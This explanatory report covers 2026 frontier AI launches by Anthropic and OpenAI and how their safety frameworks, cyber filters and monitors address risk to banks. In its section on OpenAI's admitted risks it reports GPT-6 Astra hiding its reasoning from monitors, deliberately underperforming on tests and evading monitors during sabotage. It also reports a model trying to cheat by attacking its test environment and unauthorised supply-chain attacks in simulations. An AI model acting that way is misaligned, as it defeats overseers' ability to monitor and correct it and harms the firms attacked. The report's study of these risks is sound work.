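| Blocking a release | No rating does so automatically; Anthropic promises delay only for its most capable models, and only if it has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | High and Critical ratings do, until the leadership accepts the safeguards |

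### What a capability test leaves out

A capability test shows what a model can do under set conditions. To estimate the harm to a sector, a developer would also need to know who might attack, what those attackers can already do with other models, how many firms run the vulnerable software, how fast the firms can fix it, and whether one firm's failure would bring down others.

Suppose a model raises a criminal's chance of breaking a certain payment program from 1% to 50%, and each break-in costs the bank $20 million. If one bank runs the program, the expected loss from an attempt rises by $9.8 million (0.49 × $20 million). If 200 banks run it and the same exploit works at all of them, the expected loss rises by $1.96 billion. The model gets the same test score in both cases. Neither figure includes losses at banks that don't use the program but lose depositors in a resulting panic.

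A model that scores low on hacking may still disrupt hundreds of lenders that depend on it if it stops working or gives them all the same bad advice. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's thresholds cover this. A model rated Critical, on the other hand, could make banks safer if their engineers used it to repair shared software before criminals got hold of anything similar.

The best reason for developers to measure capability is that they can test a model before launch. They don't know which banks run which software or how nervous those banks' depositors are. Even the European Systemic Risk Board did not estimate how likely its crisis scenarios were. With so many unknowns, a company could produce almost any forecast of harm to the sector, and competition would push it towards a reassuring one. A test result is harder to explain away, such as a model breaking into a well-defended browser.

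Measuring capability is also a cautious approach, at least as OpenAI does it. The company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Since the same ability can threaten banks, hospitals and power companies, a safeguard that blocks it protects all of them without a separate forecast for each.

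This is a good argument for testing capability first, but a weaker one for stopping there. Anthropic's trouble with the biology tests suggests that capability thresholds are less clear-cut than they look. A developer could also respond to a high score by finding out how many firms run the kind of software that the model can break. It would not need a precise forecast to learn, for example, that 200 banks share one program. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to this second step.

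### How much the policies promise

Even where a framework covers a risk, the company's commitment may be too vague to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from established practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

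Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median was 20%.

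Two of the weaknesses matter especially for banks. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of. A company that checks only for weapons and hacking is unlikely to notice that its model has led many lenders to make the same decision. Every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted this limit stated as a probability and a severity. A supervisor could challenge a limit such as a one in 1,000 chance per year of stopping payments at ten banks much more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

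The researchers graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's score of 34% predates version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the pause commitment but added Risk Reports, so the score may no longer be a fair measure.

### What happens when prevention fails

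Even with better scores, each company would still be planning mostly for itself. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how organisations would coordinate their response if prevention failed. Even safeguards that work 99% of the time will eventually let something through. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would then all have to act, perhaps without having discussed who would do what.

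Mengesha thinks companies neglect this because a developer that delays a launch or keeps an emergency team on standby bears the cost itself, while the benefits are spread across everyone who avoids the harm. Committing to a firm plan also leaves a company less room to negotiate with regulators and rivals.

Both companies' policies take other developers' actions into account, but partly by allowing weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its own if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible for one company, but if several developers reason this way in turn, each release may add only a little risk while the total risk to the banks keeps growing.

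Mengesha proposes a register of planned responses, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing or government contracts, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

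A bank might plan to respond to a wave of attacks by using a frontier model to find and repair its security flaws. The model's developer might plan to respond to the same attacks by switching off the model's cyber abilities until it knows who the attackers are. Both plans are reasonable, but together they would leave the bank without its main tool during the attacks. The register would reveal the conflict in time to resolve it.

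Mengesha also wants companies to act on signs of real-world harm, as well as on their own test results. In finance, these might include outages at several banks on the same day. A framework could then account for sector-wide harm without anyone having to predict it before launch. The trigger would need careful setting because, as Mengesha acknowledges, false alarms would damage its credibility and create pressure to loosen it, while a trigger that is too slow would let harm build up.

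Mengesha's case for the register relies largely on comparisons with nuclear safety, pandemic planning and the protection of critical infrastructure, fields that had decades to build trust and agree on terms. AI has no settled list of accidents to plan for, and companies may file vague plans if precise ones could cost them money. The collected response plans would also be useful to an attacker, although Mengesha would let the authority restrict who could read them.

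## Why did Anthropic withhold Claude Mythos Preview when its own policy did not require it?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and the company did not yet have filters good enough to stop customers from misusing that ability. On 7 April 2026, it announced that only a small group of partners would get the model, to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

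Early signs in training had led Anthropic to expect a very capable model. For the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. In later tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Before the launch, Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft blog post. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

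Anthropic also assessed the four kinds of risk that its policy does cover, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It judged that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would be low even if it released the model to everyone. It thought the risk of sabotage by the model was very low, though higher than for earlier models. It concluded that the model fell short of the automated-research threshold, but with less confidence than for any previous model. None of these findings required Anthropic to withhold the model from the public.

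### What the cyber tests found

Mythos Preview did so well on standard hacking tests that some stopped being useful. It solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from a public set called Cybench, on each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software from short descriptions, it succeeded 83% of the time on the first try, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

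A test on the Firefox browser showed a bigger change. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and asked it to turn them into working exploits. Mythos Preview could exploit four of the underlying bugs, whereas Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a real attack would have been harder.

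Outside testers also found limits to what Mythos Preview could do. It was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defenders. It failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. In April, therefore, there was stronger evidence that it could attack a badly defended office network than that it could attack a power station. By June, it had completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to UK AI Security Institute findings reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models.

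The flaws the model found in real software may be the best evidence for Anthropic's caution. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement, but Anthropic was withholding the details of many others until fixes were ready.

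### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners for its early-access programme, Project Glasswing. They included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, the Linux Foundation and several security companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

The choice of partners makes sense if the aim is to protect many firms quickly. If Microsoft repairs Windows, every bank that runs Windows can install the repair, including banks outside Glasswing. But those banks could not use the model to check software they had written themselves, and many banks have a lot of old software of their own.

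Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity: to search their code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the code, and practise attacks on their own systems. Anthropic monitored three kinds of use: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; those that are sometimes innocent but carry a high risk of harm, such as developing exploits; and those that are usually innocent, such as looking for flaws. It blocked none of them automatically, to avoid hindering the partners' security work. It planned to block the first kind, and often the second, in models for the general public.

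Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, or about $2 million each if split equally among some 50 organisations. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners would share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

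Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. They included organisations in power, water and healthcare, sectors that the first group had mostly lacked. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply for.

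### Good judgement or missing rules?

Anthropic arguably used good judgement in a case its rules did not cover. Nobody can list every danger in advance, so a company that does only what its policy requires will sometimes do too little. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model and gave access to people who could repair widely used software. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released such models. A cruder rule, such as a ban on all outside use of models this good at hacking, might have worked out worse because it would also have excluded Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

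A less flattering view is that Anthropic's policy did not cover the risk that mattered most, so the outcome depended on the judgment of a few people at the company at the time. Anthropic had removed cyber operations from the policy in February, the same month its staff began using Mythos Preview. In March, the policy contained no promise to withhold a model that could break into a bank's systems. The April decision did not commit Anthropic to do the same next time, when a rival might already be selling something similar.

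Anthropic's rules about cyberattacks are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for legal compliance. Anthropic describes two tiers of risk, which help determine the safeguards a model needs before a broad release. A model in the lower tier can help with known methods of attack but still needs people to complete a large operation. A model in the higher tier can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods as it goes.

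In June, Anthropic put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in the lower tier. Mythos 5 performed at least as well as Mythos Preview on the company's own cyber tests, so Mythos Preview would presumably have been in that tier too. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5 was capable enough to need extra safeguards, so even the rules on hacking did not cover what worried the company.

Anthropic's judgement in April looks sound, but it left other companies with no rule to plan around. A useful rule could set conditions for release instead of banning it at a certain test score. For example, it could specify how long the filters must withstand expert attack, or how many of the serious flaws already reported must have fixes.

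### The dispute over the risk discussion

People also disagreed about whether Anthropic had followed the rules that did apply. Under version 3.0 of its policy, if it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the new model changed its assessment. It published one on 7 April. But Anthropic mentioned in its announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so critics argued that the discussion was late.

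Others replied that a public deployment normally means one the public can use, and the public couldn't use this model. The critics pointed out that Anthropic had cited this requirement when explaining the discussion, which suggests that it counted Glasswing as a public deployment. If so, it is hard to see why access for 40 more organisations counted but earlier access for Microsoft or Apple didn't. Anthropic may have written the passage when it still planned a general release and forgotten to change it.

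Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the model was released. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it had decided "to release the model to a small number of partners", but in a footnote it wrote that "the model has not been released".

The critics' second, weaker complaint was that Anthropic may have missed a deadline. If Anthropic used a model internally that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, the policy set a 30-day deadline for publishing a discussion of those risks. Anthropic published its discussion 42 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. But even the critics thought this case was unclear. Anthropic rated the added risk of sabotage as very low, which may not count as significant, and the policy did not say how soon it had to decide whether a risk was significant.

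From an earlier discussion, a bank would have learned that a much more capable model existed, but little about the danger to the bank, because the required topics were weapons, sabotage and automated research. The dispute matters more because it showed that the policy had rules for internal use and public deployment but none that clearly covered limited release. Anthropic later reworded the requirement, so that by June it applied to a model significantly more capable than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks".

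### Why Anthropic released a public version in June

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had "yet to develop". A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* said the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

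Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other things. At launch, only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity filters.

The cyber filter works in two steps. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity as it handles each request and flags suspicious requests. A second AI model then examines the flagged requests and helps decide whether to block them. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. A business that connects its own software to Fable 5 gets a refusal by default, but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer.

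The underlying model had not become any less dangerous. These scores from Anthropic show that Mythos 5 was somewhat better at hacking than the model the company had withheld in April:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned Firefox crashes into working exploits | 70.8% | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Reproduced a known flaw on the first try (CyberGym) | 83.1% | 83.8% | 78.1% |
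| Average share of the steps to an exploit completed in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 69% | 78% | 40% |
| Crashed fully patched open-source programs | 76.7% | 80.0% | 61.5% |

Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tests because its filters send cyber requests to Opus 4.8. The filters make a large difference to an attacker who wants working exploits, but a much smaller one to someone reproducing known flaws, because Opus 4.8 already does that nearly as well as Fable 5 would without filters.

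Anthropic attributed the change to better filters. They caught 407 of 410 attempts at the Chrome test, after 27 turns on average, though nobody was trying to evade them. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the filters, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably couldn't prevent such methods completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they did much damage. To help catch them, it began keeping 30 days of records of all use of its most capable models.

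The two statements, made a week apart, are hard to reconcile. A partial explanation is that Anthropic said on 2 June that it was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise, and the ones it released on 9 June were strong but imprecise. Anthropic admitted that these filters would sometimes block harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. The filters took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the figure would presumably be much higher for a bank's security team. Such a team would have to be admitted to one of Anthropic's restricted programmes to use the model's full abilities.

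A US government order interrupted access to both models soon after the launch, but Anthropic later restored it and kept the same split in later versions. With the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In November, it released Fable 5.2 to everyone and let organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). By then the price had fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview had cost. Over seven months, Anthropic had moved from inviting partners to vetting applicants, so a small bank can ask for access, but Anthropic still decides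 whether to grant it.

### Did Anthropic assess the effects on finance or other sectors?

Neither the April nor the June system card has a section on how the model might affect banks, hospitals, power companies or any other sector. Anthropic's June card includes finance only as a test of how well the model does financial work. Anthropic may have studied the wider effects privately.

Anthropic clearly had finance and other critical infrastructure in mind. When it launched Glasswing, it mentioned the software that runs banking systems and power grids and stores medical records, and warned that the consequences for economies and public safety could be severe. For legal purposes, it also counts $1 billion of financial damage as large-scale harm. But it did not estimate how likely Mythos Preview was to cause such damage, or how much safer a limited release would be.

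In June, Anthropic estimated that for most of its new partners, a major attack on the partner could affect more than 100 million people. Counting the people affected is a reasonable way to find important software, but it could miss some of the firms that matter most to the financial system. A clearing house, for example, may deal with only a few dozen banks and no members of the public. To see why it matters, Anthropic would have to work out what would happen to those banks, and then to their customers, if the clearing house stopped operating.

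## How did OpenAI release a model it had rated Critical for cyber risk?

OpenAI's rules allow it to release a model with even the highest risk rating if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and it judged that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards did. It limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to approved users and gave everyone else a version that refuses such work.

### From first warning to release

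On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said it would have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model.

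OpenAI was already tightening its security because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. It had paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many tasks involving Astra were still on hold until staff could move them to better-protected computers. Ten days later, it restarted a large training run for future versions.

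On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its first model to reach that level. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system that together gave an ordinary user full control. In another test, on recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code from web pages, it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. Banks depend on this kind of software, so these findings were also evidence of a danger to the financial sector.

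Irregular, an outside evaluator, found a similar jump in ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra succeeded at 39% of the hard challenges and Sol at 17%. Neither solved any in the hardest group, which Irregular calls "Elite".

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical and 27 days after the first warning. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra adapted for security work, which it also rated Critical but offered only to selected customers. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, to the public.

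### Why the highest rating is not a ban

OpenAI rates a model on what it can do without safeguards, but decides whether to release it by estimating the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A Critical rating therefore calls for stronger safeguards but does not forbid a release.

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra for an attack and against the model doing something harmful that nobody had asked for. The company trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and stay within its instructions, then added filters and monitoring in case the training failed.

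Refusals alone would not reliably stop a persistent attacker. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker tries ten tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰). If a filter also stops 99% of the requests that get past the model, that chance falls below 1%.

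The 99% figure is made up, and the calculation assumes that a trick that fools the model is no more likely than any other to fool the filter. If the same tricks tend to work on both, the second layer adds much less protection. OpenAI tests for this by having people and other AI models attack its safeguards, but this testing can only find tricks that the testers try.

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it gives no number for how low the risk must be. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a search of the literature for a measurable standard for resuming work after a pause. The search found none apart from RAND's levels for protecting model weights. A bank can check that OpenAI added safeguards to Astra, but not whether they reduce the risk enough.

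There is also a case for releasing such a model quickly, because OpenAI argues in its October policy paper that the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give defenders an advantage before attackers catch up. On this view, every month of delay wastes some of that advantage. But the argument mainly supports giving defenders advanced hacking abilities, which OpenAI could have done without a public release. The public version gives a small bank only part of the benefit, because it can review the bank's code but can't attack the bank's systems to see which flaws matter.

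### Who can use which abilities

The public version of Astra will check code for security problems and write patches, but it refuses to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI also assesses accounts for risk. If an account looks suspicious, the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and the monitoring system considers more of the user's history.

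Another monitor examines Astra's own reasoning and actions when the model uses tools, such as a browser or a programmer's terminal, and can stop an action that appears unauthorised.

People who need more than the public version can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work. In August OpenAI split it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that the higher tier came with a more advanced cyber model. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to give them to Daybreak Blue members next.

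OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red, at first only to some of its members. It limited access because attackers could use the model to greatly strengthen cyberattacks, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. The model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI has since offered defenders $1 billion in credits through its *Daybreak* page, ten times what Anthropic offered its first Glasswing partners.

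OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a company has connected its own software to the model, the task stops.

This is a nuisance for a single bank, but it could disrupt many banks at once. Suppose 200 banks use Astra overnight to match payments against their records, and OpenAI adjusts the monitor in a way that wrongly flags this work. All 200 would find the job unfinished the next morning. The monitor is meant to prevent sector-wide harm but could also cause it, so OpenAI would need to introduce changes to it as carefully as a vendor introduces a patch.

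### The risks OpenAI admitted

On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to hide what it was doing, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage.

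This weakness affects ratings as well as monitoring. Testers can only rate a model correctly if it shows its full abilities in tests, so a model that hid some of them might get a lower rating and weaker safeguards. That matters less for Astra's cyber rating, which is already the highest, than for its ratings in other areas and for later models.

OpenAI found the weakness mainly by instructing the model to evade its monitors. It reported that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. In one test, the models faced very hard hacking tasks and had a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do this in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that the absence of failures in such tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

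The caution was justified. On 28 September, 25 days after the public began using GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other organisations then install, so one successful attack can reach many banks. The simulations show that Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's tests didn't carry over to all other tests, though they don't show how often it would carry out such attacks in ordinary use.

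### The UK's hardest network test

On 1 December the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a test of what the two models can do when nothing restrains them. The test used a simulated company network with strong security controls. Earlier simulations had a weak point for the models to find, but the institute did not plant one in this network. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

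| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models made and repaired their own tools and ran experiments to find a way through, which the AI Security Institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. The simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview broke into in April was much easier, yet the institute reported at the time that the model succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

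The models had an easier task because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Turning the safeguards off still made sense, because a Critical rating concerns what a model can do, and a refusal would hide that ability. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's rating of both models. The missing defenders and the setup error are better reasons for doubt, but Astra's attacks on a real browser and a real operating system also support the rating.

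Testers measuring the risk of the released product would need to know how often an attacker can get past the refusals and filters, and how much damage the attacker does before OpenAI closes the account. A long attack gives OpenAI more time to notice. Someone who asks for one piece of exploit code may finish in a minute, but the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, and a monitor could have stopped it at any point.

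For banks, the test better indicates what an attacker could do with a stolen model or an open-weight model of similar ability. If open models continue to trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, as in evidence the Bank of England cited, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and May 2027. At $168 an attempt, an attacker could try 400 networks for about $67,000. Many of those attempts would fail against alert defenders, but few criminal groups would find the price too high.

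The results also show a weakness in OpenAI's rating scale, which has no level above Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than 40% of the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did, but both are rated Critical. A bank that watches only the ratings would have seen no change in November.

### Safety cases and release reviews

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described on 18 November how it now reviews models. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives the details. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

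The reviews differ because each stage carries different dangers. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on keeping the model off the internet. Once staff use the model, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews any alarms from internal use again. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

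OpenAI is also working towards safety cases for training. A safety case is a harder standard to meet than a list of completed tests, because a gap in its argument counts against the model. In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. All four specialise in studying AI models.

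None of these steps examines the effects on a particular sector. The reviewers check whether the model behaves well and whether the safeguards hold, and these checks protect banks along with everyone else. The reviewers do not have to consider how many banks use the browser that Astra broke into, or what would happen if the monitor halted work at all of those banks.

OpenAI considers critical infrastructure when it offers help. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement has a section on defending critical infrastructure, and the company announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders on the day it released Astra. But help that accompanies a launch can't delay the launch if the help proves insufficient, whereas a safety case for the release could. For example, OpenAI might have to argue that the vendors of widely used software had fixed the serious flaws the model found, and a financial supervisor could check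 that claim.

### Do ratings decide how a model is released, or whether?

Since Astra reached the public with the highest rating, it is tempting to conclude that ratings now decide only how a company releases a model and no longer whether it does. The launches of 2026 fit this only partly:

| Model | Developer's cyber rating | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None under its main policy | About 50 organisations |
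| Claude Fable 5 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | Public, with cyber filters |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Lower of two tiers, under its legal compliance framework | Glasswing partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Public, with advanced cyber work for testers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Selected Daybreak Red customers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Public, with safeguards |

OpenAI uses a model's risk rating to decide which dangers its safeguards must cover, but who gets each version depends on that version's safeguards and sometimes on a government. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating, but OpenAI released Astra to the public and Cyber to a small group because they differ in how much hacking they will do for a user. Anthropic separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in the same way. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rated only High, began with a limited preview that the US government had requested.

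The other half of the claim, that ratings no longer decide whether a model is released, is harder to test. No developer is publicly known to have permanently withheld a model because of its cyber rating. But a model that failed its review might never be named or announced, so public launches are a biased sample. The possibility of a Critical rating slowed Astra, and OpenAI says it would withhold a model with inadequate safeguards. So far it has not had to demonstrate this publicly with a model it wanted to sell.

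The companies' formal rules also do little to explain why Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, although its main policy had no cyber threshold and didn't require it to. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below Critical and released it, although the AI Security Institute found it about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

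By the autumn, both companies offered a public version with filters and gave fuller access to organisations they had vetted, but they had used the time before public release differently. Anthropic took 63 days from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5, and its partners could use Mythos Preview throughout to repair shared software. OpenAI took 27 days from its first warning to releasing Astra, and spent them mainly on its own security and safeguards. Those safeguards make it harder to attack a bank with Astra, but they do not fix the software flaws that someone could exploit with another model.

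## Who was told or consulted before these models launched?

US officials and a small group of companies and testers chosen by the developers heard about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before launch. Most financial supervisors outside the United States seem to have learned about Mythos Preview from the public announcement. OpenAI named several of the organisations that tested Astra but declined to name the infrastructure operators it gave early access. The clearest case of an outsider changing a launch is the US government's influence on the release of a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6.

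Being told about a model does not give someone a say over its launch. An official who gets a briefing can prepare, but the developer may not want comments. Testers and invited experts can point out problems, but the developer can ignore their advice. Only someone who can delay or restrict the launch has power over it. Early access lets a bank repair its own software but gives it no say in who else gets the model.

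| Model | Date (2026) | Who | What they received | Before or after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Before 7 April | Senior US officials | A briefing on its abilities | Before |
| Mythos Preview | Weeks before 7 April | Many launch partners | The model | Before |
| Mythos Preview | Week of 7 April | Heads of large Wall Street banks | A meeting with the Treasury secretary and Federal Reserve chair | Same week |
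| Mythos Preview | By mid-April | Morgan Stanley and BNY | The model | Confirmed after |
| Mythos Preview | By mid-April | UK AI Security Institute | The model, for testing | Results after |
| Mythos Preview | By 21 April | US National Security Agency | The model | Reported after |
| Mythos Preview | 2 June | About 150 more organisations | An offer of the model, subject to security checks | After |
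| Mythos Preview | By June | US cyber defence agency (CISA) | The model | After |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August | White House | Notice that OpenAI would delay the release | Before |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 2 September | US government | A voluntary review | Before |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before 3 September | UK AI Security Institute, Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan and four unnamed firms | Versions to test | Before |
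| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | The model | At launch, days before paying users |

### US officials and the first partners

Anthropic briefed senior US officials on how Mythos Preview could be useful in both attack and defence before it let anyone outside the company use the model, according to an unnamed Anthropic official in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The official said that involving the government early "was a priority from the start" and mentioned talks with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, later confirmed that the company had briefed the administration. "The government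 has to know about this stuff," he said, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

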